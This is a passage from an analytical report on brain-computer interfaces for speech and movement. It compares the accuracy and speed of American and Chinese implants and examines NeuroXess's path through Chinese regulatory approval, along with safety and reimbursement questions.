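*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test of a speech BCI in daily life. The participant, Casey Harrell, has ALS and is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted four arrays, each with 64 electrodes that pierce the brain, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Without the BCI, he communicated at six or seven words a minute, through expert interpreters or with a head-controlled mouse.

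At first a researcher had to set up each session. From day 281 his carers could do it themselves in about 20 minutes, and on days he used the system, his average time on it rose from 3.7 hours to 9.5. Over 19 months he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

When the man with ALS copied sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In his own conversations, the system got 53.3% of sentences completely right. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% mostly correct. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* adds all three figures to get 92%, while NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) gives 79% because it counts the corrected sentences separately.

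The drop from 99.2% to 53.3% is less dramatic than it looks, because one wrong word spoils a sentence and his sentences averaged nearly 11 words. If errors were independent, getting about 94% of words right would make 53.3% of sentences perfect. He also judged strictly and used an older decoder for most of the period. But his "mostly correct" rating could be generous, since he gave it to the sentence "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

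Harrell began by vocalising, at about 30 words a minute. He later switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less and raised his speed to more than 50 words a minute. In the copying tests, 96.5% of words were decoded correctly when he spoke silently, compared with over 99% when he vocalised. NeuroXess has not published a comparable test of its Mandarin decoder.

#### Decoding without a microphone

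The Mandarin participant's live test needed a microphone to mark the start of each syllable. Card and colleagues avoid this problem through the way they train their decoder. Every 80 milliseconds their network gives a probability for each of 39 English speech sounds, for silence, and for a "blank" that adds no new sound. During training the software has the text of the sentence but not the timing of its sounds. It therefore adds up the probability of every way those sounds could spread across the recording:

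$$P(\text{sounds} \mid \text{signal}) = \sum_{\text{alignments}} \ \prod_{t} P(\text{label}_t \mid \text{signal})$$

The word "me" has two sounds, *m* and *ee*. Over four time steps, they could align as *m, m, ee, blank* or *blank, m, ee, ee*, among other ways. Training raises the total probability of all the valid alignments, so nobody has to mark where the *m* began. The same method should work with Mandarin syllables or parts of syllables as the labels, and it would remove the need for a separate onset detector.

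A word-sequence model and then a large language model select the final wording, typically about 1.8 seconds after he finishes. The decoder keeps adjusting as he talks, so he needs little or no daily speech calibration.

*Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, describes how Harrell's wife cleans the skin around the metal sockets in his head each morning and plugs him into the computers. Harrell would like the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn brain activity directly into a voice. The implant in NeuroXess's spinal-injury participant has the advantage of already being wireless, but NeuroXess has not reported any speech decoding from it.

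### Words, letters and Chinese characters

Harrell averaged 49.7 words a minute in the silent copying tests. The published speed for the Mandarin participant is, by coincidence, also 49.7, but in characters a minute. At one and a half characters to a Chinese word, that is roughly 33 words a minute, and her actual reading pace is only 20.

"Character" also means different things in English and Chinese. In an English typing study, a character is a single keystroke, and a word takes about five. So 110 characters a minute is about 22 words in English but about 73 in Chinese, where a word averages about 1.5 characters.

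Accuracy has a similar problem, because a two-character word is wrong if either character is wrong. At the Mandarin participant's 73.1% character accuracy, about 63% of words would be right if errors were independent, a word error rate of roughly 37%. The language model may also have already contained the sentences used.

It is fairer to compare each speed with normal speech in the same language. Harrell's average of 56 words a minute is about 35% of the normal rate for English, if that is taken as 160 words a minute. The Mandarin participant's reading pace is about an eighth of the normal rate for Mandarin.

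### Typing with fingers that do not move

Harrell is a participant in BrainGate, a long-running US trial of piercing electrodes. In March 2026 other BrainGate researchers reported a different way to produce text. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave two paralysed people a standard English keyboard that they operated by trying to move their fingers. Each of the ten fingers had three gestures (up, down and curled), which gave 30 movements to decode. A language model then corrected the decoded text.

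Calibrating the system took as few as 30 practice sentences. One participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. That is nearly three times the 39 correct characters a minute that BrainGate's *publications timeline* lists for typing in 2017. Both participants used the system where they lived, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*.

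The faster typist has a spinal cord injury in the neck, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. He started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and sped up with practice, while the decoder's design stayed the same. The second participant, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute (Nature Asia, 2026). With only two participants and such different speeds, 110 characters a minute is a poor estimate of how fast the next user would type.

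The typist is probably the best match for NeuroXess's spinal-injury participant, whose only published score is 5.2 bits per second with a cursor. If each keystroke counted as a choice among 30, the typist's top speed would be about 9 bits per second. This comparison favors the typist, because a language model corrected his text and a cursor test has no such correction. Even so, ten-finger typing is a much better way of writing than anything NeuroXess has reported from its participant.

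This kind of typing should also work for Chinese, through pinyin. At four keystrokes per character, 110 keystrokes a minute would give about 27 Chinese characters, close to the Mandarin participant's reading pace. Handwriting decoding would be harder to adapt. *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication* explains that the English version only has to distinguish a few dozen letters, whereas Chinese has thousands of characters.

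Neuralink has a similar keyboard. Its participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which does not give an error rate.

### Two wireless implants for speech

The wireless speech implant Harrell wished for came closer in the second half of 2026. Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, implanted its device in its first long-term participant in June and announced on 14 September that she was using it to speak. She is in her 60s and has a motor neuron disease. She can still talk a little, and her husband often understands her, but most other people struggle to.

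She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The company published two of her sentences that were decoded without errors, including "Okay, I have a lot to say." It did not publish her speed, the size of the vocabulary or how many of her other sentences contained errors. This is good evidence that a fully implanted device can decode free speech, which NeuroXess has yet to show, but it is not good evidence that the device does so reliably.

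Neuralink announced its first speech figures on 28 October. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute during the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the trial. The main measure is safety over 12 months, and the secondary measure is speech performance.

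Huxiu, a Chinese business site, points out that Neuralink has not disclosed whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was given the sentences in advance. Harrell's silent copying was slower but more accurate, with errors in 3.5% of words. But Harrell had spent many months using and training his system, so Neuralink's result is still remarkable for a first week.

| Source | Participant and implant | Task and vocabulary | Speed | Accuracy | Period |
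|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Man with ALS; piercing, wired | Own conversation; 125,000 words | 56 words a minute | 53.3% of sentences fully right before correction | 19 months |
| Jude and colleagues | Man with spinal injury; piercing | Typing on 30 keys | 22 words a minute at best | 1.6% word errors | A series of sessions |
| IT之家 | Person with ALS; Neuralink, piercing, wireless | Task not given; 125,000 words | 75 words a minute | 5.8% word errors | First week |
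| Paradromics | Woman with motor neuron disease; piercing, wireless | Free speech; vocabulary not given | Not given | Not given | Three months after surgery |
| Qian and colleagues | Woman with epilepsy who could speak; surface, temporary | Five sentences read aloud; 394 syllables | About 30 characters (20 words) a minute | 73.1% of characters | 13 days |

NeuroXess is well behind the American groups in decoding speech. Its system was slower and less accurate, even though its Mandarin-speaking participant spoke normally and the American participants had lost some or all of their ability to speak clearly. Part of the gap comes from the language and from having only 13 days with the patient.

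### Other Mandarin decoders

NeuroXess is much closer to the lead among systems for Mandarin. One rival was developed at the same hospital. In July 2025, Huashan and the Shanghai start-up INSIDE described a decoder tested in ten epilepsy patients. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025) reports that the patients trained it by reading 54 characters aloud for about 100 minutes, after which it could decode 1,951 characters.

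Like Yuan and colleagues' decoder, it identifies the opening consonant and the remainder of each syllable separately, so it can recognise *mao* after learning *m* and *ao* from other characters. It identified over 83% of the opening consonants and over 84% of the remainders. Multiplying them gives an idea of how often it would get the whole syllable, ignoring tone:

$$0.83 \times 0.84 \approx 0.70$$

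That is almost the same as the 71.2% that Qian and colleagues reported for whole syllables after nine hours of recordings, so INSIDE seems to need much less training. It also tested ten people instead of one. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of error may not be independent and the public accounts don't explain how INSIDE tested the decoder.

The system can produce 1,951 characters, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately it decodes a sentence. China Daily's *Breakthrough in Shanghai lab gives voice to thought* (2025) reports that the patients communicated through "their thoughts alone" and that sentences appeared in under half a second. The training involved reading aloud, as it did for NeuroXess. Neither account gives a character accuracy rate.

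In *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* (2025), Feng, Cao and colleagues in Zhejiang province ran a better test of new sentences. They recorded brain activity from four epilepsy patients through thin depth electrodes. The patients read 407 characters, one for almost every Mandarin syllable, three to five times each, and then read 100 common sentences once each. For the best participant, median character accuracy was 71.0%, and 30% of the sentences were decoded without error.

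NeuroXess's decoder got only 20.4% of syllables right after five readings of each. The Zhejiang result used a language model, so the two numbers measure different things, but the size of the gap suggests that splitting syllables into parts makes better use of limited data. Feng, Cao and colleagues also checked that the sound of the patients' voices had not leaked into the brain recordings, a check not mentioned in the NeuroXess study's methods.

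NeuroXess's system worked in real time, whereas the Zhejiang team decoded its recordings afterwards, using the audio to mark where each character began and ended. But the Zhejiang team went further in showing that a decoder can handle sentences from outside a small fixed set.

None of these three Mandarin studies involved people who had lost their speech. Trials of Beinao-1, a wireless implant from the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and a partner company, have come closer to doing so. The implant has 128 channels above the dura. In May 2026, Science and Technology Daily reported that 16 people had received it, including people with spinal injuries, stroke and ALS. It could decode nearly 100 Chinese words from participants with ALS.

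A 100-word list is far narrower than a vocabulary built from 394 syllables, but it could cover requests for water, pain relief or a change of position. Its users also have the disease that a speech implant is meant to help. The report doesn't include accuracy, speed or how much speech they had left.

According to the same report, Beinao-1 has operated safely for over 55,000 hours, an average of about 3,400 hours per person. That is not far below the total for Harrell, who used his system nearly every day, so the figure more likely counts the time the implants were running than the time people spent controlling something. Even so, 16 people have had a permanent implant, the longest for over a year, which is a broader safety record than NeuroXess has with the two paralysed users publicly known by June 2026.

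### Cursors, wheelchairs and a robotic dog

Neuralink has the highest cursor scores. By January 2026, several of its 21 participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that Tesla North gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. One went above 10 in his first week, about twice the spinal-injury participant's peak of 5.2.

The size of his grid is unknown, and it affects the comparison. On Neuralink's 1,225-target grid, 10 bits per second is about 58 net correct selections a minute. On a 36-target grid, he would have needed about 61 a minute to reach his score. His raw selection rate could therefore have been as high as Neuralink's, but on much larger targets, which are easier to hit.

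Most of the evidence for Neuralink comes from the company. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* notes that this evidence consists largely of trial registrations and company posts, with little peer-reviewed reporting on safety or performance. The same is true of NeuroXess's permanent implant, but Neuralink has described repeated results from several people, while NeuroXess has released one score from one man.

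NeuroXess's 5.2 bits per second compares well with results from academic systems. Harrell, who was also the participant in Singer-Clark and colleagues' cursor study, averaged 2.90 bits per second with electrodes in the speech area, where surgeons would not normally put them for cursor control. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a 19-year-old with epilepsy peaked at 4.15 bits per second with an earlier NeuroXess array.

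Card and colleagues also compared Harrell's brain-controlled cursor with an eye tracker. The brain cursor scored higher on a fine 14-by-14 grid (2.90 bits per second to 0.80), but the eye tracker scored higher on a coarse six-by-six grid (2.59 to 1.67). A home-control menu with a few large buttons for lamps and fans is more like the coarse grid. NeuroXess has not published a comparison with eye tracking, which needs no surgery, so it is hard to tell how much the implant adds to home control for people who can move their eyes well. NeuroXess's spinal-injury participant reached 5.2 bits per second, which is higher than both of Harrell's eye-tracking scores, but that was a peak in a standard test.

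The closest Chinese rival for controlling movement is a wireless implant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with electrodes that pierce the brain. According to China Daily, one user who had lost all four limbs in a high-voltage accident played chess and racing games with it. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2025) describes another man, paralysed by a spinal cord injury in 2022, who received the device in June 2025. Within weeks he could control a cursor and a tablet. He later steered a wheelchair around his neighbourhood and sent a robotic dog to collect a food delivery.

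The researchers combined two decoding methods and reported that performance improved by more than 15%, but they didn't report a bit rate that would allow a comparison with NeuroXess. They also reported a delay of under 100 milliseconds between brain signal and command. Xinhua calls this shorter than the body's own reaction time, but reaction time includes noticing something and deciding what to do, which a BCI user also has to do.

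The spinal-injury participant has also controlled a wheelchair and a humanoid robot, so the two Chinese projects have shown similar abilities. The academy's trial is ahead in one way, because steering through a neighbourhood is harder and riskier than steering on a hospital ward. The robotic dog and the humanoid robot may each have needed only a simple command. Neuralink reported in July 2026 that trial participants had steered and reversed wheelchairs and adjusted the seats, according to BASENOR's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds* (2026). None of these accounts gives the number of wrong turns or emergency stops.

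NeuroXess is furthest behind in everyday use. In December 2025, its participant with a spinal injury was training for two hours a day. One Neuralink participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and Harrell's implant helped him hold a job.

### Surface coverage against signal detail

Surface arrays cover a wider area of the brain than piercing ones but record less detail from individual neurons. So far, that detail seems to have mattered more than coverage for decoding speech. In 2023, the UCSF surface system and Willett's piercing system both got roughly a quarter of words wrong, but Willett's had a vocabulary more than 100 times as large. Piercing systems have since cut their error rates to a few per cent, and no surface implant appears to have matched that with a vocabulary of the same size.

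Better electrodes are only part of the explanation. Harrell's decoder was trained on many months of his sentences, while the Mandarin decoder was trained on only 13 days of recordings and was still improving when the recordings ended. A fair test would train a surface array's decoder for the same amount of time in someone who has lost the ability to speak.

*Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, from UCSF, describes work with surface implants in three people, recorded between September 2022 and November 2025. An array that covers a wide area is well suited to decoding speech and gestures together. But Harrell both speaks and controls a cursor through four small arrays in his speech cortex, so wide coverage may be less necessary for this than researchers once thought.

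Surface signals are good enough for simpler decisions. With four minutes of training data, a surface array from the American company Precision Neuroscience detected with nearly 80% accuracy whether someone was trying to speak, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. That could help find the start of a silent syllable, which is much easier than identifying the syllable.

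The evidence on durability is mixed. More than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays could still detect neurons firing after 19 months, which counts against the idea that piercing electrodes inevitably fail within a year or two. But a chart from Neuralink (2024) shows its first participant's daily best falling from about 8 bits per second to 2 within days, then climbing back to about 8. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that he later reached 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes active. Piercing designs therefore risk losing electrodes, but that doesn't have to end useful control.

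A surface implant may well provide enough detail for switching on a lamp, and the choice of implant could then depend on safety. That may favour a design like Neuracle's approved hand-function implant, which stays above the dura. If NeuroXess's electrodes sit beneath the dura, whether the stronger signal is worth the extra surgery depends on how many patients have complications over several years. NeuroXess has published only two months of follow-up from one man.

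## March to July 2026: the route to regulatory approval

To sell its implant in China, NeuroXess needs approval from the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The NMPA approved a rival implant on 13 March 2026: NEO, a hand-function device from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital carried out the first commercial implantation of NEO on 13 July. On 21 July, NeuroXess announced that its own system had entered a special review programme for innovative devices.

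That system is the permanent, battery-powered type that the participant with a spinal injury received. The application does not cover the temporary array and decoder that turned another participant's Mandarin speech into text.

### From a first patient to a product

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. On 30 June 2026, the NMPA issued guidance that puts every implanted BCI in Class III, the highest-risk class. China Briefing attributes this to the risks of surgery and the remaining clinical uncertainty. It also notes that Class III devices need more clinical evidence and take longer to reach the market.

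A company usually starts with an exploratory study in a few people, to find out whether surgeons can implant the device safely and whether it works roughly as intended. The company can still change the electrodes, software or training at this stage. It then settles the design and runs a registration trial, whose results support the application to sell the device. This trial normally takes place at several hospitals, with the main measure of success chosen in advance. NMPA reviewers assess the results along with laboratory tests and manufacturing records. Any approval covers a stated use in a stated group of patients.

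NEO's exploratory study began in October 2023 and was to enrol nine participants at four hospitals, according to BiotechHunter's *Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy*, a copy of the study's registry entry. The registration trial of 32 people was due to start on 20 May 2025, according to Syfrah (2025), another registry copy. Approval came less than ten months after that date.

| Stage | NEO | NeuroXess's implant |
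|---|---|---|
| Exploratory use | From October 2023 | From October 2025; two paralysed users publicly known by June 2026 |
| Registration trial | From May 2025, 32 participants | Recruiting in July 2026 |
| Approval for sale | 13 March 2026 | None by July 2026 |
| First commercial implantation | 13 July 2026 | None |

If NeuroXess's trial started in late July 2026 and everything went as fast as it did for NEO, approval could come around May 2027. That is probably optimistic, since NeuroXess's surgery is more complicated and the company had less experience with its permanent device when the trial began.

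### What NEO's trial measured

The main test was the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), in which an examiner watches someone handle objects and move the arm. Each task is scored from 0 (no part of the movement) to 3 (normal performance). The examiner scored each participant's unassisted grasp before surgery, then their grasp three months after surgery with the implant controlling an air-powered glove. The main result was the percentage of participants whose assisted score exceeded their first score by enough points to count as a response. The registry copies don't include that threshold.

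Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all 32. Even a perfect score in a group this small leaves some uncertainty. The lowest true response rate that fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.89$$

so the rate among similar patients is probably at least 89%.

That is a very good result, but the comparison was an easy one. The glove supplies the force, so a person who can't close a hand would presumably grasp better with it however it was switched on, including by voice or with a button under the elbow. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that the whole system works but not that a brain implant works better than a much cheaper switch. A comparison group using voice-controlled gloves would have avoided the need for sham brain surgery, which would be hard to defend ethically.

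Neuracle's trial also measured hand function with the device switched off, to see whether patients had recovered any movement of their own. Fudan University describes one such recovery in a 40-year-old man named Dong, who lost the ability to grasp in a car accident. He received the implant in November 2024 and trained for at least six hours a day. A month later he could lift a cup with the glove. After doctors removed the implant, he wrote his name without any device, supporting his right hand with his left.

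Mao Ying, who led the trial, thinks that the implant and the training helped new circuits to form. That is plausible, because Dong's recovery had been stuck for four years, but the training alone might have achieved some of it. He also had his operation six months before the registration trial was due to start, so he was probably in the exploratory study. (Fudan University says that he kept the implant for two years, which can't be right, because the article appeared 16 months after the operation.)

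*China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.*, by Paradromics, a competitor, reports 36 NEO implantations, 18 months of follow-up and no serious adverse events related to the device. The 18 months can apply only to the earliest patients, since the registration trial was less than ten months old when the NMPA approved the device. The absence of such events in 36 people can't rule out a complication that affects as many as 8% of patients.

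### A simpler device with a narrower job

Gong (2026) reports in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* that the NMPA approved NEO for people aged 18 to 60 who are paralysed by a spinal injury in the neck and cannot grasp. They must also have some upper-arm function left, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. The glove can close a patient's hand around a cup, but patients must use their own arm to bring the cup to their mouth.

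NEO is a simple implant, with eight contacts that lie on top of the dura. It can be simple because telling whether someone is trying to grip is close to a yes-or-no decision, for which a few fairly coarse signals can be enough. Steering a cursor is more demanding. According to China Daily's *Policy, venture capital powering commercial rollouts* (2026), NEO draws its power wirelessly from outside the body and has no battery to replace.

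NeuroXess's electrodes go beneath the dura. The reports from December 2025 left this unclear for the spinal-injury participant, but Qi (2026) reports in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* that the company has since described the system as subdural. Surgeons have to open the dura, lay the film on the cortex and run a cable to the unit in the chest. NEO's patients had none of these steps, so their results are little help in estimating how often the steps go wrong.

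NEO's success also makes it harder for NeuroXess to show that its more demanding operation is worthwhile. NeuroXess is testing its implant with the same kind of glove, and no device can improve on NEO's response rate of 100%. The company would need a finer measure, such as how many points patients gain, how quickly they can pick things up or whether they can move fingers separately. The NMPA may not require proof that the device is better than NEO, but a surgeon choosing between the two would want that proof.

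### NeuroXess's registration trial

NeuroXess's trial (NCT07720882) is listed as recruiting in TrialX's copy of its registry entry, dated 25 July 2026. Neuracle's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *A Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy*, states that its trial was meant to provide a basis for product registration. NeuroXess's entry has no such statement, but the trial is almost certainly its registration trial, because the entry describes a multicentre test of safety and efficacy, which the company needs next.

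Everyone in the trial receives the implant and then trains with it, including with the glove. Researchers assess them one, two, three and six months after surgery. Instead of comparing them with an untreated group, the trial compares their results with a target value, a minimum success rate fixed in advance. In a typical trial of this kind the device passes if

$$\text{lower confidence limit of the response rate} > \text{target}$$

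Suppose the target were 70% and the trial had 30 participants (both numbers are invented). If 27 responded, the response rate would be 90%, with a lower limit of about 73%, and the device would pass. If 26 responded, the lower limit would fall just below 70% and the device would fail. The target and the number of participants therefore matter as much as the headline percentage. TrialX's copy omits both, along with the hospitals and the main outcome measure. NEO's trial is the obvious model for that measure.

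The entry requirements are very close to NEO's. Participants must be 18 to 65 years old and have had a neck injury between the second and sixth vertebrae for at least a year. They must have weak finger muscles and very poor scores for grasping, gripping and pinching. They must also be able to bring a hand to the mouth, even if slowly or with great difficulty (a score of at least 2 out of 3).

The spinal-injury participant would probably fail that last requirement. The reports describe him as unable to move below the shoulders, which would prevent him from bringing a hand to his mouth. The first motor participant and the Mandarin participant would not qualify either, because the trial excludes people with active epilepsy, brain tumours or other problems besides a spinal injury that could make an implant risky.

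The trial will test the device in a different group from the people whose results made NeuroXess known. That choice makes sense for a glove that moves only the hand, but the trial will produce no evidence about people who can't lift their arms, who have the most to gain from controlling a computer and a home by thought.

Qi mentions a 26-year-old who, according to the company, became able to eat unassisted and draw birthday cards. That is closer to the trial's intended outcome. The company doesn't give a hand-function score or say how much the glove contributed.

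### What special review changes

The Center for Medical Device Evaluation, the NMPA's technical reviewer, runs the special review programme. NeuroXess says its implant is the first flexible subdural BCI to enter the programme. According to a 2025 NMPA announcement, special review is for advanced devices that are the first of their kind in China, lead internationally and have significant clinical value. Companies in the programme get more contact with the expert reviewers and more technical guidance during development and registration.

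This could save a good deal of time, because reviewers might tell NeuroXess early that its outcome measure is unsuitable or that its battery needs another safety test, and the company could fix the problem before applying. The timing is convenient, since the registry listed the trial as recruiting only four days after the announcement.

Li Xiaojian, a researcher who founded another BCI company, told Qi that the programme bypasses routine evaluation procedures for Class III devices. The NMPA's description does not suggest that NeuroXess can skip the evidence. Tao Hu said in the same article that the company would use the opportunity to speed up its multicentre trials and the registration review, so both were still to come.

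The device's entry into the programme shows that the reviewers consider it new and promising enough for extra attention. They have not yet judged whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Until they approve it, NeuroXess can implant it in trials but can't sell it.

### Home control and speech as products

The device under review is meant to restore hand movement. Its name in TrialX's copy is "implantable brain-computer interface system for compensatory hand motor function", nearly the same as NEO's official name. Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* explains that the NMPA now builds these names from set parts, including how the device makes contact with the body and its function. A name that specifies hand motor function doesn't cover operating a lamp or producing text.

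#### Switching on a lamp

It is unclear how the June guidance applies to home control. The guidance defines a BCI medical device as one that decodes signals from the brain or spinal cord in real time, interacts with an external device, and aims to improve, restore or replace a function of the central nervous system (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*). Turning on a lamp through an implant could count as replacing a lost function if the user can't move. But Cisema lists "other daily assistance applications", along with entertainment and virtual reality, among the non-medical uses that the guidance excludes.

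The exclusion is probably aimed at consumer products, such as a headset that lets a healthy person dim the lights. The NMPA regulates a product according to its intended use, and helping a paralysed person act independently is a fairly clear medical purpose. NeuroXess would still have to state that purpose and support it with evidence. Selling the implant as a non-medical product is hardly realistic, because the company could then make no medical claims, and few hospitals would perform brain surgery to implant a home-automation device.

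Home control could more easily follow as a second use of an approved hand implant. The spinal-injury participant used the same type of implant for a glove, a cursor and household devices, so the extra work would mainly be software and testing. Under the NMPA's 2025 announcement, changes to the registration of advanced innovative devices also go through special review, which might speed up such an extension. But a trial of assisted grasping can't show whether someone can reliably turn off a heater or call for help at night. For that, researchers would need to count successful commands, wrong commands and the times the system was unavailable.

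#### Turning speech into text

A speech product is much further away. The Mandarin participant's array lay partly over the brain area that controls the mouth. A hand implant's electrodes would normally go over the hand area, further up the same strip of cortex, so a software update is unlikely to turn the hand device into a good speech device. The hand trial also excludes people whose arm weakness comes from ALS, one of the main groups that need a speech implant.

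NeuroXess would have to combine its permanent hardware with a speech array, show that the decoder works in people who cannot speak, and then run a separate registration trial. That trial would need its own main measure, perhaps character accuracy on sentences participants choose themselves.

### Safety evidence for an implant meant to stay

A six-month trial can detect problems with the operation and early healing. It is much less informative about problems that appear later, and patients might keep the implant for decades. If NeuroXess enrolled 32 people, as Neuracle did, and followed each for six months, it would collect 16 person-years of experience.

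The BrainGate trial of piercing electrodes has about twice as much. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* covers 14 people and 12,203 days, or 33 person-years, an average of 872 days each. The researchers recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, report that 35 of the 68 involved irritation or other skin changes around the incision or the metal socket in the scalp. NeuroXess's design has no socket, so it should avoid many of those events, but it has a chest unit and a long cable that BrainGate's doesn't.

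#### Infection and bleeding

Surgeons will want to know how often patients develop an infection, a bleed or a leak of the fluid around the brain. Xing and colleagues list all three as known complications of the temporary subdural grids used in epilepsy, but warn that rates from short-term grids can't be applied directly to permanent implants. An infection in the chest pocket is different from one at the brain, so investigators should report the two separately and follow each until it resolves.

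Complications could be more common if doctors later offer NeuroXess's implant more widely. The trial excludes people with lasting moderate or severe effects of a head injury, which is sensible for participants' safety, but accidents that break the neck often injure the head too. Two BrainGate participants with earlier brain injuries missed preventive medicine and had seizures four days after surgery.

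#### Movement and signal loss

If a thin film shifts by a few millimetres, each contact records from a different patch of cortex and the decoder may stop working well. Scans after surgery and later would show whether the implant had moved. But a weaker signal does not prove that the film has moved or that tissue is damaged. Xing and colleagues recommend first repeating the test under the same conditions and checking the power, connections and software. If the change persists, doctors should examine the patient even when the equipment seems to be working.

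Long-term results from other subdural implants are encouraging, though they come from very few people. A person with a spinal injury could still use one at home after five years. Its battery still worked, and the electrical resistance of its electrodes had stabilized within six months. The woman with ALS who received an implant in Utrecht in 2015 used hers independently at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation.

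She used the system less after about the sixth year and stopped after seven and a half because she could no longer control it reliably. Her doctors found no technical fault. A six-month trial would never reveal this kind of failure, which matters a great deal to someone with no other way to communicate. Xing and colleagues therefore want patients to have a tested fallback before surgery, and they consider the sudden loss of a function someone relies on a possible safety problem in itself.

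#### Replacing the battery and removing the implant

Each battery replacement will require another operation, which risks infection. NeuroXess needs to show how long the battery lasts when someone uses the implant all day, whether surgeons can safely disconnect the cable from an old chest unit, and whether the new unit works with the existing electrodes.

A film on the cortex is harder to remove than contacts on top of the dura. Tissue can grow around an implant, and surgeons may have to reopen the dura and separate the film from the brain's surface. Doctors have removed NeuroXess's temporary arrays after days or weeks, but that is little evidence about removal after five years. The company should report when surgeons leave parts behind, because those parts can affect later scans and operations.

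Some patients will want to keep a working implant after a trial ends. Xing and colleagues say researchers should agree with them in advance who will provide technical support, what happens if that support stops and who pays for removal. They also propose recording the final status of every implant, including those that patients stop using.

### Who pays

Approval alone won't make a device affordable. Paradromics puts the total cost of a NEO procedure at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $41,000 to $69,000. The government sets the fee for the procedure itself at about $900, or 1 to 2% of the total, and the device is the largest part of the rest. In December 2025 a hospital in Wuhan carried out the first operation under the new pricing rules, and research grants paid for it.

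China's National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees public health insurance, created three billing categories for BCI services about a year before NEO's approval. Provinces including Sichuan, Hubei and Zhejiang have begun setting prices, according to China Briefing. GMT8 Press' *The world's first brain-computer interface innovative product* reports that the administration gave NEO an insurance code on 15 March, two days after the approval.

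That code identifies the product in the billing system. Public insurance can't pay for NEO without it, but Paradromics says that public insurance was not yet paying. Some articles treat the code as if it meant the product was insured. Conventus Law, for instance, describes BCI technology as moving into "regulated, reimbursable medical practice". China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that some commercial health insurance had included NEO by July, but gives no figure for how much patients would have to pay themselves.

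NeuroXess can use the same billing categories if the NMPA approves its implant, so it may not have to wait long for a code. It has not announced a price, but its system could easily cost more than NEO because it has more parts, requires a longer operation and will need new batteries.

Insurers may also ask for evidence that the registration trial isn't designed to provide. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* draws on the history of deep brain stimulation to argue that BCI trials should compare implants with existing aids, such as eye tracking. It says they should also measure hours of daily use, the burden on carers, repeat operations and device replacement. For home control, the most useful comparison would be with voice commands, which a person with a spinal injury can often use without surgery and at very little cost.

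## October to December 2026: everyday tests, new funding and the planned share listing

On 16 November 2026, while its implant was still in a registration trial, NeuroXess published results from SimLife, a testing ground for everyday tasks. A paralysed man called Mr Song used the permanent implant there with an AI system to get around, shop, operate household devices and socialise. The company reported that he completed linked travel tasks at the first attempt 84% of the time. These tests of movement control did not involve the Mandarin participant's speech decoder.

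Less than three weeks earlier, NeuroXess had raised 700 million yuan, about $98 million. It may also be preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the 84% covers

Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026) describes Mr Song leaving an apartment, steering a wheelchair through a gate, finding a shelf in a shop and paying without moving his hands. It applies the 84% figure to the full trip. It also mentions social and work tasks but doesn't describe them.

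The figure probably doesn't cover shopping or paying. *脑虎披露“三全”脑机接口最新进展，AI协同下连续出行任务一次性完成率达84%* (界面新闻, 2026), which relays the company's numbers, reports it only for going out, avoiding obstacles and moving forward.

Even the narrower wording could mean either that 84% of whole journeys succeeded or that 84% of separate tasks did, such as getting out of the door. In the second case, a journey of three such tasks would succeed only about 59% of the time.

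Neither account gives the number of attempts. If the company counted successes and rounded to a whole percentage, there were at least 19 attempts, because 16 out of 19 is the smallest result that rounds to 84%. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 97% if there were 19 attempts, or from about 75% to 91% if there were 100.

It is also unclear what counted as success, such as whether he could brush against an obstacle or have a helper step in. "Single attempt" presumably means that he did not have to start again, but he may have corrected mistakes along the way. He may also have practised the route many times.

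### Why a chain of tasks is harder

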